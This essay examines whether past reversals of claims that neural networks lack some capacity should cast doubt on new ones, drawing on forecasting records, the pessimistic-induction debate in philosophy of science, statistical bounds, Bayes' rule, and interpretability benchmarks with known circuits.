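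The paper also reports on a much larger sample of 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected by searching the online literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates were little better than random guesses, and experts' dates were as widely scattered as everyone else's, which supported the low opinion of expert predictions. The sample did not support the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, though a few well-chosen anecdotes could make it look convincing.

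Even a large collection can leave out denials. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a mistake in an earlier version of the institute's dataset. Mitchell Kapor had bet Ray Kurzweil that by 2029 no computer would pass the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. The dataset counted Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's. A similar mistake would be easy to make with claims about networks, because "we see no reason to think that the model represents X" looks less like a finding than "the model represents X" does.

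AI Impacts also tried to measure the bias in public predictions. It argues that people are more likely to announce a view if they think others don't share it, and that people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it. Surveys should have less of this bias, since people answer them whether or not their views are surprising. The typical predicted date was earlier in public statements than in surveys, but by less than a decade on a very rough estimate. So the bias was probably real, but much too small to explain why predictions ranged over more than a century.

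### Reasons to expect the opposite bias

There is also a good case that publication and memory hide reversals, or at least favour claims of absence. The survey of limitations shows that papers about what language models cannot do are plentiful, and researchers have no obvious difficulty publishing them. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* reports its null result in its title. Apple's puzzle study became famous because it reported a failure. When companies are promising machines that reason, evidence that the machines don't is news, so the usual preference for positive results may be weak or even reversed.

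People also retell claims of incapacity that held up. The reversal curse has a memorable name and a simple example, and several teams have since confirmed it while trying to fix it. Dreyfus is famous largely because his scepticism about the AI of his day proved right. Surprising outcomes seem more likely to become famous, and a claim of incapacity that survives widespread enthusiasm can be as surprising as one that is overturned.

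Many reversals go unnoticed. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that when later papers cited the studies that had failed to replicate, only 12 per cent of the citations mentioned the failure. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, are more optimistic about science's ability to correct itself. They followed 228 psychology papers and compared each one's citations after a failed replication with what its earlier trend implied. Citations fell by 14 per cent on average, from about 24 a year to about 21, and the decline grew with time. The correction is still slow, because most of the citations remain.

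Something similar happens with language models. Bowman found papers still citing an outdated failure from 2017. The rabbit couplet reached a wide audience, but probably it is mainly specialists who know that GPT-type models can track word order without position codes. Someone who learned about language models from the introductions to research papers could easily underestimate how many old claims that these models lack a capacity have been overturned.

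The direction of the bias therefore depends on the source of the examples. Popular articles and lists of sceptics' mistakes contain too many reversals. Introductions to technical papers probably contain too few, because authors keep citing limitations that others have overcome. For a carefully sampled list, the main worry is the tests that researchers never wrote up. Those tests are more likely to have had null results, so leaving them out would tend to make the overturn rate among tested claims too high, but nobody has measured by how much.

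### Forecasts collected in advance

Forecasting surveys collect claims before the outcomes are known, so fame and memory cannot affect which claims get counted. In October 2026, Todd, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts about the previous 18 months and concluded that most people had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated it the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

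Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median guess of about 2054 for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or the size of the economy by now.

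Todd's evidence partly avoids selection because he made several of his forecasts as a member of a standing panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Members answered set questions before anyone knew the results, so answers stayed in the data even if they were dull or accurate.

Other kinds of selection remain. Todd chose which questions to discuss, and he added company leaders' statements and a published scenario to the survey data. Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also reveals more underestimates than overestimates. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in September, as his FrontierMath forecast did, but it usually can't prove too high until the year is over. In October it was still too early to tell whether his forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue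 for the leading AI companies was too high. Early scoring can't explain errors as large as the ones in mathematics, though.

A survey in which every question had reached its deadline gives a more mixed picture. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers of 421 people with what had happened by the end of 2025:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
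|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

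Two forecasts were almost exactly right, three were clearly too low and two were too high. Fixing the questions in advance prevents selection of the claims, but these forecasters were still an unusual group. Most had heard of the survey through a newsletter about AI or its posts on social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

We can learn little from either set of forecasts about how often claims of absence are wrong. A forecast is about a future public number that anyone can check, whereas a claim that a model lacks a capacity is usually about something inside an existing model, and checking it takes an adequate test. Someone who expected 32 per cent on FrontierMath misjudged how fast developers would build better models, but could still have been right about everything the models of 2025 lacked. A high score also doesn't establish which capacities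 the newer models have, since they may have used a shortcut.

Todd's results are more relevant to claims about the future, such as "no language model will ever do this". Such claims are in effect forecasts of what developers will achieve, and most people have recently been too pessimistic about this.

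## Is it a fallacy to argue from past reversals to present claims?

Anyone who uses past reversals to judge a new claim must assume that the new claim resembles the old ones, even if the record of reversals is complete and unbiased. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a similar inference, the pessimistic induction, which holds that present scientific theories will probably fail because past ones did.

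### The pessimistic induction

The idea is older than the name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, Leo Tolstoy wrote in 1893 that later generations would regard some of the science of his day much as his own regarded medieval scholasticism. The best-known modern version comes from a 1981 paper by the philosopher Larry Laudan. He listed theories that had been successful for a time but described things that scientists no longer believe in, such as caloric (heat as a fluid) and the ether (a medium that carries light). He estimated that for every highly successful past theory that we still think describes real things, there were six that did not. The usual reconstruction is short:

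1. Most successful theories of the past turned out to be false.
2. Present theories are successful in the same way.
3. So present theories are probably false too.

Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, prefers to read Laudan as attacking the link between success and truth. If success were a reliable sign of truth, most of today's successful theories would be true, and most past theories, which contradict them, would be false. But many of those past theories were successful, so success is not a reliable sign of truth. This conclusion would hold even if every present theory were true.

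Both readings apply to neural networks. The first is the argument from the record, while the second is an argument against one particular reason for claiming that a network lacks a capacity. For example, if the way a network was trained were a reliable sign of what it lacks, Othello-GPT should have had no internal representation of the board, but it had one.

The older debate includes a claim of absence. In 1823 the chemists Jean Louis Prevost and Jean Baptiste Dumas wrote that their failure to isolate the colouring matter of blood made it almost certain that nobody ever would. About forty years later, scientists had isolated and analysed haemoglobin. In 1895 the physiologist Charles Richet, who also hand-picked his examples, used this case to argue that history makes it unreasonable to say that science will always fail to answer a question.

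The argument from the record avoids one weakness of the pessimistic induction. In *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, Ruhmkorff repeats Jarrett Leplin's observation that the simplest version of the induction undermines itself, because it uses present theories to show that past ones were false and then concludes that present theories are probably false. The argument from the record uses findings that networks have a capacity to refute claims that they lack it, and then casts doubt only on other claims of that kind, not on the findings.

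There is also nothing wrong with track records as such. Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, points out that people rely on them whenever they calibrate an instrument or decide whether to trust a witness. He describes several ways in which such reasoning can fail:

- Somebody may have collected the cases in a biased way, like an assistant who shows a researcher only the black ravens.
- The subject may be changing. Lipton doesn't infer that what his children don't know today they won't know tomorrow.
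- The record may certify itself, as when someone calls an instrument accurate only because they already trusted its readings. A coder would make this mistake by marking a claim as "held" because a second team had used the same weak probe and also found nothing.

### Base rates

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argues that the induction is invalid even if Laudan's history is correct. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, use a medical test to illustrate the problem. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. Most positive results are wrong, even though the test has low error rates, because the disease is so rare.

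Lewis thinks that if true theories were rare in the past, most successful theories could have been false even though success was a reliable test of truth. Laudan's examples would then show only that true theories were rare.

In the case of neural networks, the test is a search of the internals, and the result that suggests absence is finding nothing. Suppose a search detects 90 per cent of the capacities that are present and never reports one that isn't. Its record will depend heavily on how common the capacities are:

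| | Capacity present in 950 of 1,000 cases | Capacity present in 500 of 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Null results | 145 | 550 |
| Null results that are wrong | 95 | 50 |
| Share of null results that are wrong | 66% | 9% |

If two-thirds of past null results were wrong, this might show only that researchers had been looking for capacities that networks usually have. Even a poor search will produce few wrong null results if the capacity is rare. If the capacity is present in 20 of 1,000 cases and the search detects only 2 of them, 18 of its 998 null results, or about 2 per cent, are wrong.

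This objection refutes the direct inference that methods are unreliable because many claims were reversed. It matters less to someone who only wants to know whether to believe the next claim. If that claim comes from the same mixture of cases as the old ones, the 66 per cent figure still applies, whatever the cause.

Magnus and Callender reply that nobody knows whether the proportion of theories that are true has stayed the same. Laudan's record applies to the present only if true theories are about as rare now as they used to be, which his opponents deny. Anyone who could find out how many present theories are true would no longer need the argument.

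The mixture has probably changed for neural networks as well, but it's hard to say in which direction. Networks have become more capable, so a claim that they lack a given capacity is more likely to be false than it was in 2020. But researchers stop denying capacities that others have found, so the ones they still deny may be ones that networks are less likely to have.

#### Wholesale and retail arguments

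Magnus and Callender conclude that philosophers should give up wholesale arguments, which are about all or most of science, in favour of retail arguments about particular things. Physicists came to believe in atoms because of specific experiments, not because theories about atoms had a good track record. It is a wholesale argument to say that people have often been wrong about what networks lack, and a retail one to say that a particular probe would have missed the capacity. The distinction is a matter of degree, and an argument from the track record of one type of probe falls between the two.

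They accept statistical arguments when the base rate can be worked out independently. Physicists looking for the W particle, for example, could use well-tested theories of other particles to predict how often other events would look like it. There is no such independent check for scientific theories in general.

Neural networks are closer to the W particle in this respect. Lewis suggested a valid way to test the pessimistic conclusion, which was to take a random sample of theories known to be false and count how many had been successful. Saatsi objects that nobody can define the set of false theories to sample from. It might include only the proposals of eminent scientists, or everything ever published. But researchers can create their own set of networks with known capacities, by training the capacities in, and count how often a search misses them. This gives the search's sensitivity, *s*.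 If the search never gives a false positive and finds the capacity in a share *f* of new cases, then the capacity is present in a share

*b* = *f* / *s*.

In the second column of the table, the search found the capacity in 450 of 1,000 cases, and dividing 0.45 by 0.9 gives the correct answer, 0.5. The calculation requires a record of every search, including unpublished ones. It also assumes that capacities that researchers train into a network are as hard to find as those that develop without specific training, but the trained ones may well be easier to find.

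### The turnover fallacy

In 2002 Marc Lange identified a different problem, which Saatsi explains with a company whose ten-member board has changed 240 times in ten years. All 240 changes may have been in one seat, while the other nine members served the whole time. So the number of changes doesn't show how secure a typical seat is, and a new member can't infer from it that most of the board will probably be gone within a year.

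Claims about networks could easily follow this pattern. Suppose critics make one claim about language models in general on each of ten topics, and nine of those claims still stand. On the tenth topic, how many facts a model can combine without writing out the steps, critics first say that no model can combine two, then that none can combine three, and so on, until new models have refuted twelve such claims and a thirteenth stands. Of the 22 claims, 12 (55 per cent) were overturned. Yet on any date before the last reversal, only one of the ten claims then standing (10 per cent) was later overturned.

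Lange proposes replacing the cumulative total with the premise that, at most past times, most of the theories people then accepted were false. This premise is much harder to establish. A compiler of claims about networks could follow his advice by listing the claims that still stood on the first of January each year and calculating what share were later overturned. Grouping repeated claims wouldn't be enough, because "no model can combine two facts" and "no model can combine three" deny different capacities. The compiler would also have to report results by topic.

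#### Saatsi's reply

Saatsi accepts that Lange's warning applies to predictions about which theories scientists will replace, but denies that it applies to Laudan's argument. A board member loses a seat at a particular time, whereas a false theory was false all along. And if success was the only reason to believe the theories that survived, they lose that support once other cases show that success is an unreliable sign of truth, even if those cases all come from one field.

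This is a good reply when the claims share a basis. If all 22 claims in the example rested on the argument that next-token training cannot teach such things, the twelve failures would weaken the nine original claims that still stand. The failures would count for less than twelve independent ones, though, because critics might have made the same mistake each time, such as underestimating what larger models can learn.

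Saatsi's reply also assumes that past and present theories don't differ in any observable way that matters. He acknowledges that many realists reject this assumption. It is even less plausible for claims about networks, because their topics, grounds and test histories vary so much.

Repeated failed claims on one topic can even justify more confidence in the latest one. In Ruhmkorff's example, Hercule Poirot finds that the first five suspects all have alibis. Each alibi makes the remaining suspects more likely to be guilty, so Poirot doesn't conclude that nobody committed the murder. Similarly, if there were a fixed limit to how many facts a model can silently combine, each refuted claim would rule out one possible limit and make the next guess more likely to be right. But unlike the murderer's identity, this limit hasn't stayed fixed, because developers have kept raising it with larger or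 redesigned models.

### Choosing the examples

*The pessimistic induction* (Mizrahi 2013) criticises Laudan's list because its theories were not chosen at random. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Mizrahi gathered 124 instances of the word "theory" from various sources and randomly selected 40. Scientists still accepted 72 per cent of these, had abandoned 15 per cent and were debating 12 per cent. Mizrahi argues that such a sample supports an optimistic conclusion better than a pessimistic one.

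The same criticism applies to the famous reversals of claims about networks, and a random sample of claims would avoid it. The sample would have to be fairly large, because if 9 of 30 claims had been overturned, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent.

Even a random sample of past theories may not represent present ones. Magnus and Callender compare the history of science to an urn of balls, half of which are poured into a second urn. We can't learn anything about the first urn by drawing randomly from the second unless both have the same mixture. All past theories come from the second urn. Mizrahi's optimistic figure has a further problem, since scientists may still accept some theories only because nobody has had time to refute them.

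In a related dispute described in the encyclopedia, Ludwig Fahrbach estimates that the amount of scientific work doubles every 15 to 20 years, so the theories on lists like Laudan's come from the first 5 per cent of all scientific work. Most theories from the past 50 to 80 years are still accepted, and he expects them to remain so. Brad Wray replies that someone could have made the same argument in 1950 about the theories of the previous sixty years, or in 1890 about those of the sixty years before that, and would have been wrong both times.

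Wray's reply also works against a defender who might observe that most claims about networks are only a few years old and have not been overturned, because the claim that Othello-GPT has no linear code for the board was once in the same position.

#### When one example is enough

In a later paper, *Historical Inductions*, Mizrahi considers whether a few successful but false theories could refute realism without any generalising from them. He thinks they could not, because realists claim only that success usually indicates truth. Similarly, a few smokers who never develop lung cancer don't refute the claim that smoking increases the risk. He calls it "misleading vividness" when someone lets a few striking cases outweigh statistical evidence.

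Similarly, a few famous reversals don't refute the claim that networks *usually* lack whatever their training didn't require, though Othello-GPT is enough to refute the stronger principle about surface statistics. The encyclopedia notes that history no longer plays a role in the pessimistic argument when it takes this deductive form, because any single counterexample is enough.

### A change of method

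Roush, in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, asks why past failures should matter to present scientists at all. The evidence that refuted the phlogiston theory of burning is not evidence against quantum theory. What past and present scientists have in common is that they form beliefs on the basis of evidence, so the pessimist has to argue that both are unreliable at doing so. Roush defines a person's reliability about a statement *q* as

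Pr(*q* | *B*(*q*)),

the probability that *q* is true given that the person believes it. She agrees that people should adjust their confidence to match their reliability. Suppose that on days when someone was 30 per cent confident of rain, it rained 60 per cent of the time. The next time they feel 30 per cent confident, they should raise their confidence to 60.

If present scientists were as unreliable as past ones, they would have to be much less confident in their theories. But Roush argues that present scientists use different methods, so we can't infer their unreliability from past scientists' errors. In one of her examples, earlier physicists had largely assumed that the speed of light depends on the observer's motion, because this fitted the rest of their theory. Michelson and Morley tested this by experiment, and the failure of the assumption is little reason to distrust the experiment.

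#### Are training arguments and internal searches different methods?

At first sight, the two methods differ in this way. Someone who argues from the training objective assumes what a network must lack, while someone who runs a search examines the network. Roush considers one method more reliable than another if it can catch errors that the other misses, but not vice versa. The error here is denying a capacity that is present. An argument from training gives the same answer for every network trained the same way, so it can never catch this error, whereas a search sometimes can.

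How much difference this makes depends on how accurate the search is. Imagine 100 networks with the same training, of which 60 have some capacity. The argument from training implies that all 100 lack it, which is true of 40 per cent of them. Suppose instead that researchers search each network and deny the capacity only where they find nothing. If the search detects the capacity in 60 per cent of the networks that have it, and gives a false positive in 10 per cent of those that don't, it will produce 60 null results, of which 36, or 60 per cent, are correct. If it detects the capacity in only 10 per cent of the networks that have it, with the same false positive rate, it will produce 90 null results, of which 36 are correct. That is 40 per cent, the same as for the argument from training.

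In the last case, the researchers have used a different procedure but are no more reliable than if they had relied on the training argument. Roush says that newer methods may add nothing on a particular topic, and that scientists should then be no more confident than their predecessors were entitled to be. The linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT were nearly this weak. So a search counts as a relevantly different method only if it can detect the capacity reasonably well.

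Roush puts the burden of proof on the pessimist, who has to show that scientists are still unreliable despite their new methods. This seems fair when there is strong evidence for a theory. It is less helpful to a researcher who reports that a capacity is absent after a search of unknown sensitivity. The new method may remove one reason to doubt the claim, but the search is still weak evidence for it.

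Her objection also doesn't rule out using past reversals against new arguments based on training. Someone who argues in 2026 that a network must lack a capacity because of its training objective is using the same method as the people who argued this in 2021. Most of the well-documented reversals concerned arguments based on training or architecture, so the failure of those arguments is directly relevant.

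A pessimist could object that past scientists also had newer methods than their predecessors and were still often wrong. Roush replies that each of those changes in method also invalidated the induction from earlier errors. This reply is not entirely convincing, because one could keep a record of how often new methods themselves fail. Nobody has compiled such a record, but if linear probes, larger probes and sparse autoencoders had each missed many capacities when they were new, that would be a reason to expect the same of the next tool.

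#### Possibilities that nobody considered

Kyle Stanford's version of the induction is about scientists rather than theories. He argues that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their favourite theories, so present scientists are probably failing to do so too (Magnus 2009, *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*). Magnus thinks the argument works best when applied case by case, where it threatens only conclusions that scientists reach by ruling out every other possibility they can think of, and only when they have no good reason to think their list of possibilities is complete.

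When researchers search a network's internals for some information, they test the forms in which they think the network might store it. If they find none of these forms, they often conclude that the network doesn't store the information. In both the Othello and the truth studies, the network used a form that the researchers had not considered.

Roush replies to Stanford that scientists can now rule out large classes of theories without thinking of each one. Interpretability researchers can similarly use probes with an extra layer to detect many codes that nobody has described. Ruhmkorff adds that past oversights show at most that individual scientists are bad at noticing alternatives, not that an alternative exists in a given case. Likewise, the two oversights are a reason to assume that narrow searches have low sensitivity, but not evidence that a capacity is present whenever such a search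 fails.

### What remains of the argument

The objections about base rates and changes of method together defeat the general version of the argument from past reversals, which treats every new claim that a network lacks a capacity as suspect because many earlier ones failed. Even a perfect list of past claims would not show that a new claim about a different capacity, based on a different method, is as likely to be false as the earlier ones were.

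Lange's and Mizrahi's objections are about how people choose and count their examples. A random sample of claims, with results by date and topic, would largely answer them. Both objections still stand because nobody has drawn such a sample.

A narrower argument can survive all four objections. Ruhmkorff distinguishes global inductions, which cover all of science, from local ones, which cover a single method or field. He thinks local inductions have better prospects, and uses Ioannidis's criticisms of medical research as his example. He also argues that local inductions cannot be added together to justify distrust of science as a whole.

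The most promising local induction about neural networks is about arguments that a network lacks a capacity because of how it was trained. These arguments have failed in several well-documented cases, and people still use them in much the same form. If the denied capacities became more or less common, the induction would be weaker but not necessarily defeated, since more capable networks would probably make the arguments fail more often. Claims based on searches of a network's internals have too few past cases to support even a local induction, and the sensitivity of the particular search is a better guide.

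## What overturn rate can be estimated, and what should it change about a new claim?

Nobody has drawn a random sample of claims that a neural network lacks a capacity and checked what became of them, so we have no real overturn rate yet. An invented example can still show how much we could learn from such a sample. Suppose someone draws 40 of these claims at random from published papers. Adequate tests have overturned 10 and upheld 6, and nobody has adequately tested the other 24. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume none is in dispute.

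### From 25 to 85 per cent

Among the 16 tested claims, the overturn rate is 10/16, or 62.5 per cent. The rate for all 40 depends on what adequate tests of the other 24 would find. It would be 10/40, or 25 per cent, if all 24 survived, and 34/40, or 85 per cent, if all 24 failed.

Economists call such limits worst-case bounds and owe much of the idea to Charles Manski. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) stresses that every inference needs assumptions about the population and how the sample came about, as well as data. Worst-case bounds assume nothing about the missing outcomes, so the distance between them always equals the untested share, which here is 24/40, or 60 percentage points.

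Even with bounds this wide, the list can't support an argument that reversals are rare, since the rate is at least 25 per cent. Anyone who says that most of the 40 claims are false needs at least 21 failures, and so must assume that at least 11 of the 24 untested claims would fail. Others can dispute whether that specific assumption is plausible.

Jiang and Ding (2018) had a similar problem in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, where they estimated how common HIV was in Malawi from a study with missing data. They note that worst-case bounds are often too wide to be informative, and they narrow them by distinguishing types of missing data. People compiling claims about neural networks can do the same if they record why each claim is untested. Suppose 16 of the 24 untested claims concern open models and 8 concern models that outsiders can't examine. Researchers pick 8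 of the 16 at random, test them properly and overturn 2, which suggests that about 4 of the 16 would be overturned. Apart from sampling error, the range for the overall rate then narrows from 60 percentage points to 20, between 14/40 (35 per cent) and 22/40 (55 per cent).

An easier way to narrow the range is to assume that untested claims are no more likely to be false than tested ones. The upper limit then falls from 85 to 62.5 per cent. This assumption is somewhat plausible, because researchers tend to test claims they already doubt, but it could be wrong.

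### How much can 16 results show?

The 62.5 per cent is also uncertain because 16 is a small number. One standard way to express this starts from a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely before anyone sees the data. After 10 reversals in 16 tests, the probability of each rate *r* is proportional to

*r*¹⁰(1 − *r*)⁶,

and 95 per cent of the probability lies between about 38 and 82 per cent.

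This interval is valid only if the 16 tested claims are a random sample and their outcomes are independent, and neither condition is likely to hold. If the claims came in pairs that always had the same outcome, the 16 results would carry only as much information as 8, and the interval for 5 reversals in 8 runs from about 30 to 86 per cent. Researchers' choice of what to test is a worse problem, because widening the interval doesn't correct for it.

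A larger list would not reduce the uncertainty from untested claims either. Suppose the compilers collect 400 claims and find the same proportions, with 100 overturned, 60 held and 240 untested. The interval for the overturn rate among tested claims narrows to about 55 to 70 per cent, but the worst-case bounds for the whole list are still 25 and 85 per cent. Reporting only the narrower interval would overstate how much is known.

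Even the bounds are based on what adequate tests find now. They count the 6 surviving claims as correct, though a better test could still overturn any of them.

### Correcting for what people retell

Most readers don't have a random sample. They have a handful of cases that they happen to have heard of, and the overturned claims may have been more likely to reach them. Suppose the true overturn rate among tested claims is *r*. People retell an overturned claim with probability *a* and a claim that held with probability *b*. A share *ra* of all tested claims is then both overturned and retold, and a share (1 − *r*)*b* has both held and been retold. The visible overturn rate is

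*v* = *ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*).

With invented values of *r* = 0.2, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, 200 of 1,000 tested claims are overturned, and people retell 180 of them. The other 800 hold, and people retell 160 of those. A reader therefore hears of 340 claims, of which 180, or 53 per cent, were overturned, although the true rate is 20 per cent.

The formula is easier to invert when written in odds, meaning the number of overturned claims for each one that held:

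*v*/(1 − *v*) = (*a*/*b*) × *r*/(1 − *r*).

Selective retelling multiplies the odds by *a*/*b*, so only the ratio matters. It makes no difference whether people retell nine-tenths of the reversals and a fifth of the rest, or nine in a thousand and two in a thousand. To recover the true rate, divide the visible odds by the ratio, which gives

*r* = *v* / (*v* + (*a*/*b*)(1 − *v*)).

Suppose a reader knows of 16 tested claims, 10 of them overturned. The visible odds are 10 to 6, and the true rate could be almost anything:

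| How many times likelier people are to retell a reversal (*a*/*b*) | True overturn rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 4.5 | 27% |
| 10 | 14% |

The ratio of 0.5 allows for sources that may favour claims of absence, such as the introductions to technical papers. The citation ratios of 1.6 and 2.7 from other fields would give true rates of 51 and 38 per cent. But citation is only one stage of selection, and the ratios from successive stages multiply. If researchers were also twice as likely to write up a reversal, a ratio of 2.7 would become 5.4 and the true rate would fall to 24 per cent.

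Economists have methods for estimating such ratios. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, describe two ways to estimate how the chance of publication depends on a study's result, one using systematic replications and the other using meta-studies, which combine many studies of the same question. They then use the estimated probabilities to correct the published findings.

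For claims about networks, compilers could compare a random sample of claims with the ones people retell. If popular articles mentioned 8 of the 10 overturned claims in the sample and 1 of the 6 that held, *a*/*b* would be 0.8 divided by 0.167, or 4.8. The estimate would be fragile, since it would halve to 2.4 if the articles mentioned one more claim that held. Compilers with a random sample could calculate their own overturn rate without the correction, but they could use it to judge other people's lists.

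### Time at risk

Recent claims have had less time to be overturned. People who compile the claims can account for this by counting how long each one was at risk, as medical statisticians do with patients. A claim is at risk from its publication until someone overturns it or the compilers stop searching.

Suppose a list has 100 claims, all at least a year old, and 10 were overturned in their first year, so 90 per cent survived it. Of the remaining 90, 50 are less than two years old and don't yet have a full second-year record. The other 40 do, and 8 of them were overturned in that year, so 80 per cent survived it. The chance of surviving both years is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, so the two-year overturn rate is 28 per cent. Dividing the 18 reversals by the 100 claims would give 18 per cent.

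This calculation uses the first-year record of every claim, not just the oldest ones. It assumes that newer claims will be overturned in their second year at the same rate as older ones were. That assumption could easily be wrong if researchers have become more careful or networks more capable.

A claim's age is only a rough measure of how much it has been tested, so compilers can also do the same calculation by counting adequate tests instead of years. They would estimate what share of claims survive a first test, what share of those survive a second, and so on. This requires knowing about tests that didn't find the capacity, and researchers often don't write those up.

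### Why one rate is not enough

An overturn rate averaged over different kinds of claim may be wrong for all of them. Suppose that 9 of the 16 tested claims rested on arguments from training and 7 on searches of a network's internals, and that later evidence overturned 8 of the 9 but only 2 of the 7. The rates would be 89 and 29 per cent, and the combined rate of 62.5 per cent would be a bad guide to a new claim of either kind. But splitting the claims makes each estimate less precise. With a uniform prior, the interval runs from about 56 to 97 per cent for the training arguments and from about 9 to 65 per cent for the searches, so the two overlap.

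Scope matters at least as much, for a purely mathematical reason. If each of *m* models independently has some capacity with probability *p*, the chance that at least one has it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ.

With *p* = 0.05 and *m* = 40, a claim that a particular model lacks the capacity is wrong 5 per cent of the time, but a claim that no model has it is wrong 87 per cent of the time. Real models resemble one another, so their capacities are not independent and the true difference would be smaller. Even so, claims about all models can be overturned often while claims about single models are rarely wrong, so the overturn rate for claims about all models is not a suitable estimate for a claim about one network.

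### From a rate to a new null result

Suppose researchers search a network for a capacity and find nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the capacity was there, as judged before the search. Let *s* be the search's sensitivity and *e* its false-alarm rate, the probability that it reports a capacity that isn't there. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the capacity is present after all is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)].

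If *p* = 0.5, *s* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.1, the network would have the capacity in 500 of 1,000 such searches, and the search would miss it in 100 of those. In the other 500, the network would lack the capacity, and the search would correctly find nothing in 450. So 100 of the 550 null results would be wrong, and a null result would lower the probability that the capacity is present from 0.5 to 0.18.

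With a sensitivity of 0.3, a null result lowers the probability that the network has the capacity only to 0.44, so the researchers have learned almost nothing. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a prior of 0.2, the probability falls to 0.05. If the sensitivity is no higher than the false-alarm rate, a null result is not evidence of absence.

Several weak searches can be less informative than one sensitive search. Four failed searches with a sensitivity of 0.3 and fully independent errors would lower a prior of 0.5 to 0.27, a smaller drop than one failed search with a sensitivity of 0.8 would produce. The extra searches would add even less if they shared methods.

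An overturn rate can supply the prior *p*, but only if the past claims were made without the kind of search now in question. Suppose the 40 invented claims all rested on arguments from training and each concerned a single model. Someone makes another claim of that kind, and researchers then search the model and find nothing. Before the search, the record put the probability that the capacity was present somewhere between 25 and 85 per cent. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the search changes it as follows:

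| Sensitivity of the search | Starting from 25% | Starting from 62.5% | Starting from 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 56% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 7% | 27% | 56% |
| 0.95 | 2% | 8% | 24% |

If a very sensitive search fails to find a capacity, the claim that the network lacks it is credible even on the highest estimate of how often such claims have been overturned. After a weak search, the chance that the claim is wrong stays close to the past overturn rate.

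If the past claims also rested on failed searches, their overturn rate already measures how often a capacity is present after a search has found nothing. Using that rate as the prior and then applying Bayes' rule to the new failed search would count the same kind of evidence twice.

In every version, the answer depends heavily on how sensitive the search is. Researchers can measure that sensitivity without any historical record by running the search on networks whose contents they already know.

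### Networks built to order

The most direct way to know what a network contains is to build it from a known program. Tracr, a tool from 2023, translates a short human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, so users know exactly what each part does. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that these networks look very unlike trained ones, since most of their weights and activations are zero and no two features overlap. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings from such networks may not carry over to naturally trained transformers.

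Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 more realistic transformers to follow known designs, 85 of them taken from Tracr programs. During training, they repeatedly copied activity from the network's run on one input into its run on another. They penalised the network if altering part of the design didn't change the output as it would in the program. They also penalised it if altering anything outside the design changed the output, because otherwise the network could perform part of the task there. The resulting networks have known circuits, which are the components and connections that carry out a task.

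A network like this supplies both known positives and known negatives, so researchers can measure misses and false alarms in one run. On 16 of the networks, ACDC, a method that tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed another method, subnetwork probing. Earlier comparisons had not shown a clear difference between the two, because they relied largely on circuits worked out by hand, which might have been wrong. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included a similar network, with a known circuit for predicting names, in a larger benchmark, *MIB*. In another part of the benchmark, which used ordinary language models, they found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than raw neurons for locating a given variable.

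Game-playing networks are an intermediate case. In Othello or chess, researchers can calculate the true state of the board at every move, so they know what a search should find if the network tracks the board. They don't know in advance that it does, and have to establish that by intervening on the network. After that, the network is a good test for other tools. Testing a linear probe for black and white discs on Othello-GPT, for example, would have revealed the probe's weakness.

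### What dictionaries miss

A large language model's answers can reveal some of its contents. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used this to check a sparse autoencoder, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. The researchers gave the model each borough's name and examined the five most active features. They found a feature for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs, even in their largest dictionary.

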